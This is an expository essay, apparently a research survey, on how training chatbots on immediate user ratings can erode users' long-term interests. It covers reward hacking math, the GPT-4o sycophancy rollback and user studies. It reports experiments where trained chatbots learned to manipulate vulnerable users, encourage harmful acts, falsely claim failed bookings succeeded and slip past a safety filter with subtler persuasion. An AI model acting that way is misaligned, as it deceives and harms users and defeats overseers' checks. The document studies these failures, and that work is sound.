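Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts any that can't be improved for one self without making another self worse off. This permits influence that all the selves approve of, so it could allow good teaching, though for Bob only inaction passes. How well the rule protects users depends on the value the selves give to having no chatbot. If both selves in the quarrel put that value at 0, three soothing replies pass, because the initial self values them at 0.4. If both put it at 0.5, perhaps because the user would have phoned a sensible relative, the soothing replies fail.

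Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either risks influencing people in ways they may not want or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. Their examples are small and artificial, and assume that the designer already knows every possible version of the user and how replies lead from one to another. Such examples are enough to prove that an objective sometimes fails, but not to estimate how often a real chatbot would change its users.

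### Training on simulated thumbs

A policy that would score well is a danger only if training can find it. To test whether it can, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

| Setting | Chatbot turns | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
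| Therapy talk | 1 | The user strongly wants to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| Booking help | 2 | The booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on an action | 2 | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

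The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. They repeated it in rounds:

1. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked with simulated users, starting from a pool of about 128,000 opening prompts.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
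4. KTO made the chatbot's replies more like those in the top group and less like those in the bottom group.

Before this training, the chatbot rarely behaved harmfully, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medication from her pharmacy, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

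In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations. Most users had profiles describing them as independent and gave better ratings to sound advice, while the vulnerable users had profiles describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

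Less obvious clues were also enough for the chatbot. In follow-up runs where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When they gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the conversation could reveal who was vulnerable, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of the others.

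Targeting makes the harm hard to notice. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13 percent chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users also scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. The added examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

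The other method was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting it produced a subtler kind of manipulation. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

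Williams and colleagues call what they found in these experiments "feedback gaming", which differs from the change of standard in the three-turn example. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in the user, such as changed preferences or values. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation lasts one turn and the user rates the reply according to wishes they already had. The chatbot learned to exploit users who were already dependent, but it had no opportunity to make users dependent.

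The advice setting comes closer. After the chatbot's reply, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go through with the harmful action, and the software used that probability to choose the outcome at random. A simulated user who went through with it had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly, so the chatbot gained by changing what happened to the user. The researchers describe this setup as unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

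### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Williams and colleagues rely heavily on the 2 percent result to defend their use of simulation. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging theft and that the chatbot can recognise them. Both conditions are plausible, so the experiments are good evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted harm. But they are not a reliable guide to how often this would happen, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users vulnerable and set up a booking tool that always failed.

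The researchers also assumed that users would give thumbs-ups to the conversations they valued most, but people who used Meta's chat characters often gave them to friendly farewells. Real feedback might therefore reward harmful advice less consistently than the simulated feedback did.

A user who changes over a conversation is even harder to simulate. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations people had with language models to conversations simulated users had with the same kinds of models. The human users were less sycophantic than the models, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. The difference in timing matters most for studying dependence. Human users became slightly more sycophantic as the conversation went on, but simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more so.

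Human and simulated users also differed in how they and the model influenced each other. With human users, an attempt by either side to build a personal bond tended to draw more of the same from the other, with coefficients of 0.074 from model to user and 0.139 from user to model. Simulated users kept up a high level of bonding whatever the model did, and the model gradually withdrew. More sycophancy from a simulated user predicted slightly less from the model afterwards (−0.084). A developer who used such simulated users to study the three-turn example would start with a user already close to the dependent self, and could easily misjudge what the chatbot's replies had changed.

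Imitating users' messages more closely may not make a simulator's ratings more accurate. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulators to write messages that a judge can't tell from a person's, but leaves open whether the reasoning behind those messages resembles human reasoning. A simulator could write a convincing plea for reassurance and still rate the answer differently than a real user would.

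El and Zou (2025) are more hopeful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they consider training with simulated users promising, citing a growing body of work in which language models reproduce aspects of human thought. That optimism is easier to justify when the simulator has to predict an average response at one moment than when it has to predict how one person's standards will shift after twenty conversations.

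Experiments on people can test part of what simulation leaves out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It distinguishes a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics from the efficacy of those tactics, meaning whether they change people's beliefs and decisions. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Williams and colleagues measured what their chatbots tried to do, but a language model supplied the users' reactions. They rejected repeating their whole procedure on people as costly and ethically doubtful, because it would mean deploying increasingly harmful chatbots round after round.

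### Whose utility should count

Even perfect knowledge of how users change would not settle which version of a user a chatbot should serve. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and object.

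Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would side with the original Bob, who doesn't want conspiracy theories, and with the energised Diana, whom the trainer has already changed. No rule based only on the numbers and transitions can give both answers, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Anyone who overrules tired Diana for her own good could be accused of paternalism, because she may be entitled to spend the evening on the couch.

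Denton and colleagues take this charge seriously and reject replacing immediate preferences with one fixed conception of welfare, because standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They want developers to balance several objectives and to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values, and who bears the harms.

A developer who makes the balance explicit still has to choose the weights. In the quarrel, suppose the developer gives the initial self's total a weight of w and the live ratings a weight of 1 − w. Three soothing replies then score 2.8 − 2.4w and three candid ones score 1.5, so the candid replies win only when w exceeds about 0.54. Equal weights would still train the chatbot to soothe.

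The choice of measure can also determine, without anyone noticing, which changes in the user count as good. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value" but usually measured it by whether people kept coming back, which would count a dependent user as a success.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that providers of language models offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, and that users can turn on. This mode would apply to matters such as relationships and difficult decisions, while immediate preference would remain a reasonable target for coding or summarising. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

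Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, even though no single reply was wrong. Anderson and colleagues compare the chatbot they have in mind to a therapist or mentor, whom people trust partly for being willing to say unwelcome things.

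Critics could object that this makes the provider a judge of how people should live. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode themselves, that the chatbot would justify any pushback with the user's own goals or with evidence, and that users could overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people. They recommend auditing those too.

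An opt-in mode follows the preferences a user has when turning it on, such as those of a student who decides on Sunday to get only hints with Monday's homework. If the user can switch the mode off, their preferences in the moment can override the earlier ones. In the quarrel example, a user who has already become dependent rates candid replies 0.5 and soothing ones 1.0, and so has every reason to switch from the coach to the concierge. Removing the off switch creates the opposite problem, because the assistant may then enforce preferences the user no longer has. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order her fast food.

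Anderson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the chatbot watches for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, points them out, and asks whether the user wants a different mode. The user still decides, but is asked before becoming too dependent, when their initial self may still be the one answering.

They also consider whether long-term outcomes are too hard or too intrusive to measure. They suggest asking volunteers, days or weeks later, about matters such as regret and progress towards their goals, while collecting as little data as possible. These two measures can reflect the standards of different selves. A contented, dependent user may report no regret, because the final self is the one judging. Progress towards the goals the user named at the beginning is closer to the initial self's standard, although it would penalise a user who had good reason to change those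 goals. Researchers therefore still have to choose which self's standard to use, however long they wait before asking.

Another reply to the charge of paternalism is that no option is neutral. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that interacts with people will affect their preferences whether or not its designers model the effect. Training on live ratings already favours the preferences users have when they rate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks current methods are free of value judgements, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative.

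There is also reason to distrust a chatbot's claims that it is acting for the user's welfare. When Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This doesn't prove a motive, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. But a well-being mode could also give caring explanations for bad advice, so developers would need to check what happened to its users.

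Both position papers also discuss people outside the conversation, whom user utility doesn't count. Anderson and colleagues propose adding constraints against harm to others, and Denton and colleagues warn that what benefits one user may harm everyone else. In the quarrel, candid replies may lead to an apology, which would benefit the friend. If that benefit is worth more than 1.5 and is counted in full, the candid replies score higher by the standards of all three selves. A developer could then choose candour without deciding which self to serve, but would no longer be serving only the user.

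## How training on ratings widens the gap

A rating can track utility well in the conversations a developer has collected but poorly in those the trained model later has. Training makes highly rated replies more common, including some that were too rare in the original data to affect the correlation between ratings and utility. A short derivation shows that the resulting change in expected utility depends on a single covariance.

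### The covariance formula

Take one state, and let π₀(a) be the probability that the base model gives reply a. Let R(a) be the reward for that reply, meaning its immediate rating or a reward model's estimate of it. RLHF usually looks for the policy π that maximises:

E[R] − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the replies that π gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. (It is unrelated to the β used earlier for present bias and for a rater's consistency.) The best policy is the base policy reweighted by exp(βR):

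π_β(a) = π₀(a) exp(βR(a)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

Now let U(a) be the expected user utility of reply a, judged by one fixed standard.

1. Taking logarithms gives log π_β(a) = log π₀(a) + βR(a) − log Z(β).
2. As β increases, log Z(β) grows at the rate E_β[R], the current average reward. So log π_β(a) changes at the rate R(a) − E_β[R]. Replies with above-average rewards become more common and the others become rarer.
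3. Expected utility is the sum of π_β(a)U(a), so it changes at the rate E_β[(R − E_β[R])U]. This is the covariance of R and U:

dE_β[U]/dβ = Cov_β(R, U)

The subscript means the covariance is over the current policy's replies, which change during training. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) contains the same derivative. The formula treats U(a) as fixed, so it leaves out any improvement in how the model follows up a question.

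Replacing U with R turns the covariance into the variance of R, which is never negative. The average reward therefore can't fall as β increases, whatever happens to user utility.

To separate the two parts of utility, write U = u + ℓ, where u is the utility of the present turn and ℓ is the discounted later part. If the rating measures the present turn perfectly, so that R = u, then:

dE_β[U]/dβ = Var_β(R) + Cov_β(R, ℓ)

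The first term is the present benefit of training on ratings. Losses in the later part outweigh it when Cov_β(R, ℓ) is below −Var_β(R), meaning that each extra point of rating goes with a later loss of more than one point on average. If the covariance is negative but above −Var_β(R), users still gain from training, but by less than the rise in ratings. When raters misjudge the present turn or try to forecast the later part, R differs from u and the first term becomes Cov_β(R, u).

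### Guessing and asking under pressure

In the guess-or-ask example, a guess has a rating of 0.6 and a later part of 0, and a question has a rating of 0.2 and a later part of 0.8. If the base model guesses half the time, the variance of the rating is 0.04 and its covariance with the later part is −0.08. As training starts, utility therefore changes at a rate of 0.04 − 0.08γ per unit of β, so it falls at a rate of 0.04 when γ = 1. Utility falls whenever γ is above 0.5, which is also when asking is the better reply.

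At pressure β, the chance of guessing is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4β)).

| β | Chance of guessing | Mean rating | Mean utility | Loss compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

About three quarters of the harm occurs by β = 5. After that the model rarely asks, so training has little left to change.

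The mean rating and mean utility end up almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.61, because nearly all the remaining replies are guesses, whose later part averages zero. A developer who compared the trained model's ratings with its users' outcomes would find that they agree closely, even though utility had fallen by almost 0.2. Training has widened the gap between what users get and what they could have had, and the trained model's conversations contain few of the questions that would reveal this gap.

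How much utility falls also depends on how often the base model guesses before training. If it guesses 99 percent of the time, training can lower utility by only 0.004. If it asks 99 percent of the time, training at β = 10 raises the chance of guessing from 1 percent to 36 percent and lowers utility from about 1.00 to 0.86.

### A correlation that reverses

The rating in that example is a bad guide to utility from the start, but in an example from Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the reward starts as a good guide. A model has three possible outputs, each with a true chance of being acceptable. The reward gives 60 percent of its weight to acceptability and 40 percent to a spurious feature that raters like.

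| Output | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output has the highest reward but is the least acceptable. The base model rarely produces it, so the correlation between reward and acceptability under that model is still 0.88. For a chatbot, the third output might be a flattering reply that users love at first and later regret.

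Gans gives the starting acceptability and its limit under extreme pressure, which is 0.4. His numbers also determine what happens in between.

| β | Chance of third output | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second output with the first, and users benefit. By about β = 29, the second output has almost disappeared, leaving mainly the first and the third. The covariance is now negative, so increasing β further harms users. Above about β = 121, the trained model is worse than the base model. The mean reward rises throughout, but so little after β = 30 that a developer might think training had safely finished.

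Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version for any amount of pressure. The total change in expected utility between the base model and the trained model is:

Cov₀(U, exp(βR)) / Z(β)

Because this covariance is over the base model's own replies, a developer could in principle sample those replies and forecast the effect of training before doing it. But the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest-reward replies, which a sample may not include. For example, a sample of 100 replies from Gans's base model has a 13 percent chance of containing no example of the third output.

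Selecting among the replies of an unchanged model causes the same problem if it uses the same reward. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N replies and returns the one with the highest reward. With Gans's numbers, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84 when the system picks the best of four. When it picks the best of 100, the result is usually the third output, and average acceptability falls to 0.47. Gans recommends selecting among replies afterwards when users' aims vary, because the system can apply a different criterion for each, but that advantage disappears if the criterion is always the immediate rating.

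Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 by training policies against a reward model while a larger one stood in for the true reward. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that this study found over-optimisation follows predictable patterns in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. They object to the habit of assuming that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, which makes over-optimisation easy to miss.

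*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

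They also repeated the language-model experiment with large and small reward models. Training on the small model's scores without a penalty lowered the large model's score from 16.4 to 9.2. Both models score the text of a reply, so the experiment demonstrates over-optimisation but doesn't measure later effects on users. Evidence of those effects comes from the simulated shoppers described earlier, whose utility fell during training as their satisfaction rose. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters may be an example from a deployed system.

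### Features left out of the reward

The later part of utility can also suffer because it competes with the present part for resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

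In their first theorem, a robot that settles on a final state leaves every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

In one example, a recommender system's total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system set to maximise only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1. If the other two can't go below zero, it reduces them to zero, leaving a total of 14.1. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below its starting value whichever pair of attributes the designer chooses.

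The second theorem gives the conditions under which this happens with any fixed, incomplete objective. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the objective omits must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are the usual reason, because the tenth unit of revenue is worth less than the diversity lost to gain it.

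If we treat immediate satisfaction as the mentioned attribute and later benefit as the unmentioned one, the theorem applies to a chatbot only where the two conflict. For example, a student can't both receive the full solution and do the exercise alone. But when someone asks for a train time, the correct answer is best for them both now and later, so training on ratings is harmless in that case. The theorem also describes optimisation that never stops, whereas developers stop after a limited amount, and one bad reply can usually do only limited damage.

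Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can avoid the loss by updating the robot's objective often enough, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. Their proof assumes that the person sees the whole state, including the attributes that the current objective omits. Collecting new immediate ratings after each version of a language model would not meet this assumption, because the ratings would again leave out the later part of the user's utility.

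### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

The covariance formula works for any trait of a reply. For sycophancy, we can replace U with A, which is 1 if the reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. At low pressure, training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Under best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose on those questions as N increased and fell on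 the others, as predicted.

The same reward made the model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. The researchers had instructed the model to either agree with the user or correct them, so its spontaneous replies might score differently. They also measured factual errors, but not what users lost by believing them.

They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions. They didn't test this, but chatbot users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages.

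In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, added that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

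The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

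The formula explains how changes that seem harmless separately could do this. Suppose the reward gives weight w to thumbs and 1 − w to the primary signal. Agreement then changes at the rate:

(1 − w) Cov(primary, A) + w Cov(thumbs, A)

If the first covariance is −0.03 and the second is 0.05 (invented figures), training reduces agreement when thumbs data has less than 37.5 percent of the weight and increases it when thumbs data has more. A developer could add a little thumbs data or slightly weaken the primary signal without crossing this threshold, but cross it by doing both.

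OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users. Its user trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial partly measured what the update had been trained to increase. Average reward can't fall under optimisation, so OpenAI could expect good thumbs ratings whether or not the model had become better for people.

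OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback. That would take account of satisfaction over a longer period, but a user who has become dependent on reassurance could stay satisfied for a long time.

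The case is good evidence that a developer may quickly withdraw a model that passed a trial based on immediate feedback. It is weaker evidence that thumbs data were the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the natural comparison. Several things changed at once, and the primary signal's reduced influence might have been enough by itself. OpenAI also noted that thumbs are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

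Neither account reported what happened to users weeks later. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days, partly from user feedback, so at least some of it was visible in the short term once enough people used the model. Slower harms, such as growing dependence, would not have been visible that soon.

### Staying close to the base model

Developers already penalise models for moving away from the base model. The covariance formula includes this penalty through β, which is the inverse of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty reduces how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction in which it first moves. In the guess-or-ask example, every β above zero makes users worse off, so no finite penalty is strong enough to prevent the harm.

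*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* also shows that, at low pressure, the divergence from the base model is about ½β²Var(R). The change in utility is about β Cov(R, U). Halving β therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter but only halves the loss of utility, so a policy very close to the base model can still have a fair share of the loss. In the guess-or-ask example, going from β = 2 to β = 1 reduces the divergence from 0.074 to 0.020 and the loss of utility from 0.076 to 0.039.

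A penalty works much better when the reward starts out as a good guide. In Gans's example, a β of about 30 is better than either 0 or 200, and Gans recommends a stronger penalty when developers can't avoid building preferences into the model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for such cases. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

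Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² is another measure of the distance between the new policy and the base policy, the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 over the new policy's replies. For a reply that has become 100 times more likely, the χ² penalty is 99, while the KL penalty is log 100, or about 4.6. With Gans's numbers, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.09 on the gain in acceptability at β = 30, and the actual gain is 0.12.

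In the language-model experiment, where training without a penalty had ended badly, the best KL penalty raised the large reward model's score from 16.4 to 16.8, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.9. So penalties can make a harmful reward useful. But the researchers found the best penalty strengths by trying several and measuring the true reward each time. A developer who has only immediate ratings can't do this for user utility, and can't calculate r either.

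Even a high r may be misleading if it comes from pooling different kinds of conversation. Suppose half of all requests are ambiguous, as in the guess-or-ask example, and the other half are ones the model can't help with, where every reply has a rating of −1 and a utility of −1. Across all conversations, the correlation between rating and utility is 0.94, because both are low whenever the model can't help. But training can change only the replies, not the requests, and among replies to an ambiguous request the correlation is −1. The penalty derived from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would be strong enough here to keep the policy where it started. That would prevent the harm, but the model would learn nothing from the ratings.

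The usual penalty compares the two models' replies to the same transcript. This is sufficient if each reply is a separate problem, but in a conversation with several turns, replies affect later states and small changes can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to patients with diabetes, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step made individual decisions close to the base policy's, but its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in each decision gave no improvement over the base policy. But the shortfall in true reward fell by about a third when the penalty applied to changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the system reaches each combination of state and action.

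Similarly, a chatbot could give replies that are each only slightly more soothing than the base model's, and after 50 of them the user might ask for little besides comfort. An occupancy penalty might detect this change in the transcripts, but it would miss changes in the user that don't affect what they type.

Finally, the base model is a limited standard for judging a policy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making an unwanted trait more common. For guessing, this change would subtract 0.4 from the reward for a guess, making it equal to the reward for a question. The model would still guess half the time, as it did before training, and users would still lose 0.20 per request compared with a model that always asked.

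## Ratings compared with later outcomes in studies of people

Platforms know which replies their users liked, but Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what someone did or helped with their problem. Several research groups have measured both satisfaction and these later effects, mostly by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

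The covariance formula connects such results with training. Suppose a model gives two kinds of reply to the same request, one of them with probability p. Let ΔR be the difference between their average ratings and ΔU the difference between their average utilities. If we ignore variation within each kind of reply, then:

Cov(R, U) = p(1 − p) ΔR ΔU

Training on the ratings initially raises utility if ΔR and ΔU have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. If either is zero, the ratings give no information about the outcome. People may like two replies equally although one serves them better (ΔR = 0), or prefer one although both serve them equally well (ΔU = 0).

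Each study measures a consequence, such as an exam score or willingness to apologise, rather than the whole of user utility. How much that consequence matters to the user has to be judged separately.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

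They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

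| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

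In all three experiments, participants were less willing to repair the relationship with the other person in the dispute after reading the kind of reply they rated higher. Participants also wrote to that person, and 75 percent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read sycophantic ones.

This may be partly because participants couldn't recognise the flattery. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and in the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described both chatbots this way about equally often. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants who thought a reply was impartial had little reason to doubt it.

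Participants also rated identical replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed a person had written them. However, the supposed source did not significantly affect how much sycophancy changed their view of the dispute.

These are strong results about ratings and intentions, but participants answered all the questions right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologised or whether the friendship survived. The comparison also lacks a neutral reply, which Cheng and colleagues say they left out because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, they instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

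Being more willing to repair a relationship isn't always better for the user either. The forum had given a clear verdict on the imagined disputes, but the real ones were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. An apology may also benefit the other person more than the user.

Longer exposure to sycophantic advice may affect more than one dispute. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that followed people over time and linked such advice to lower satisfaction with human interaction. That would be a later harm to the user, whereas failing to apologize may mainly harm the friend.

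### Thumbs-ups in risky conversations

Experiments can't show how often such advice occurs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

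The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs if the chatbot confirms their belief in a government plot against them. Distorted beliefs were the most common type of severe potential, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type was found in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

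Sharma and colleagues compared disempowerment potential with ratings in conversations on which users had submitted feedback. For each of the three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average thumbs-up rates. This is evidence from real use that users can immediately approve of conversations that carry a risk of later harm.

It is weaker evidence that the risky replies caused the approval. People who discuss their relationships may give more thumbs-ups than people who want help with software, whatever the chatbot writes. Users who submit feedback may also differ from those who don't.

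Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.018 percent of the December conversations, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message the chatbot drafted and came back to say they regretted it. In another 0.048 percent, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

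Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so even a second rating a month later might not reveal the harm.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Finding out whether people's ratings change as they get used to a chatbot takes more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest, while the colder ones were formal.

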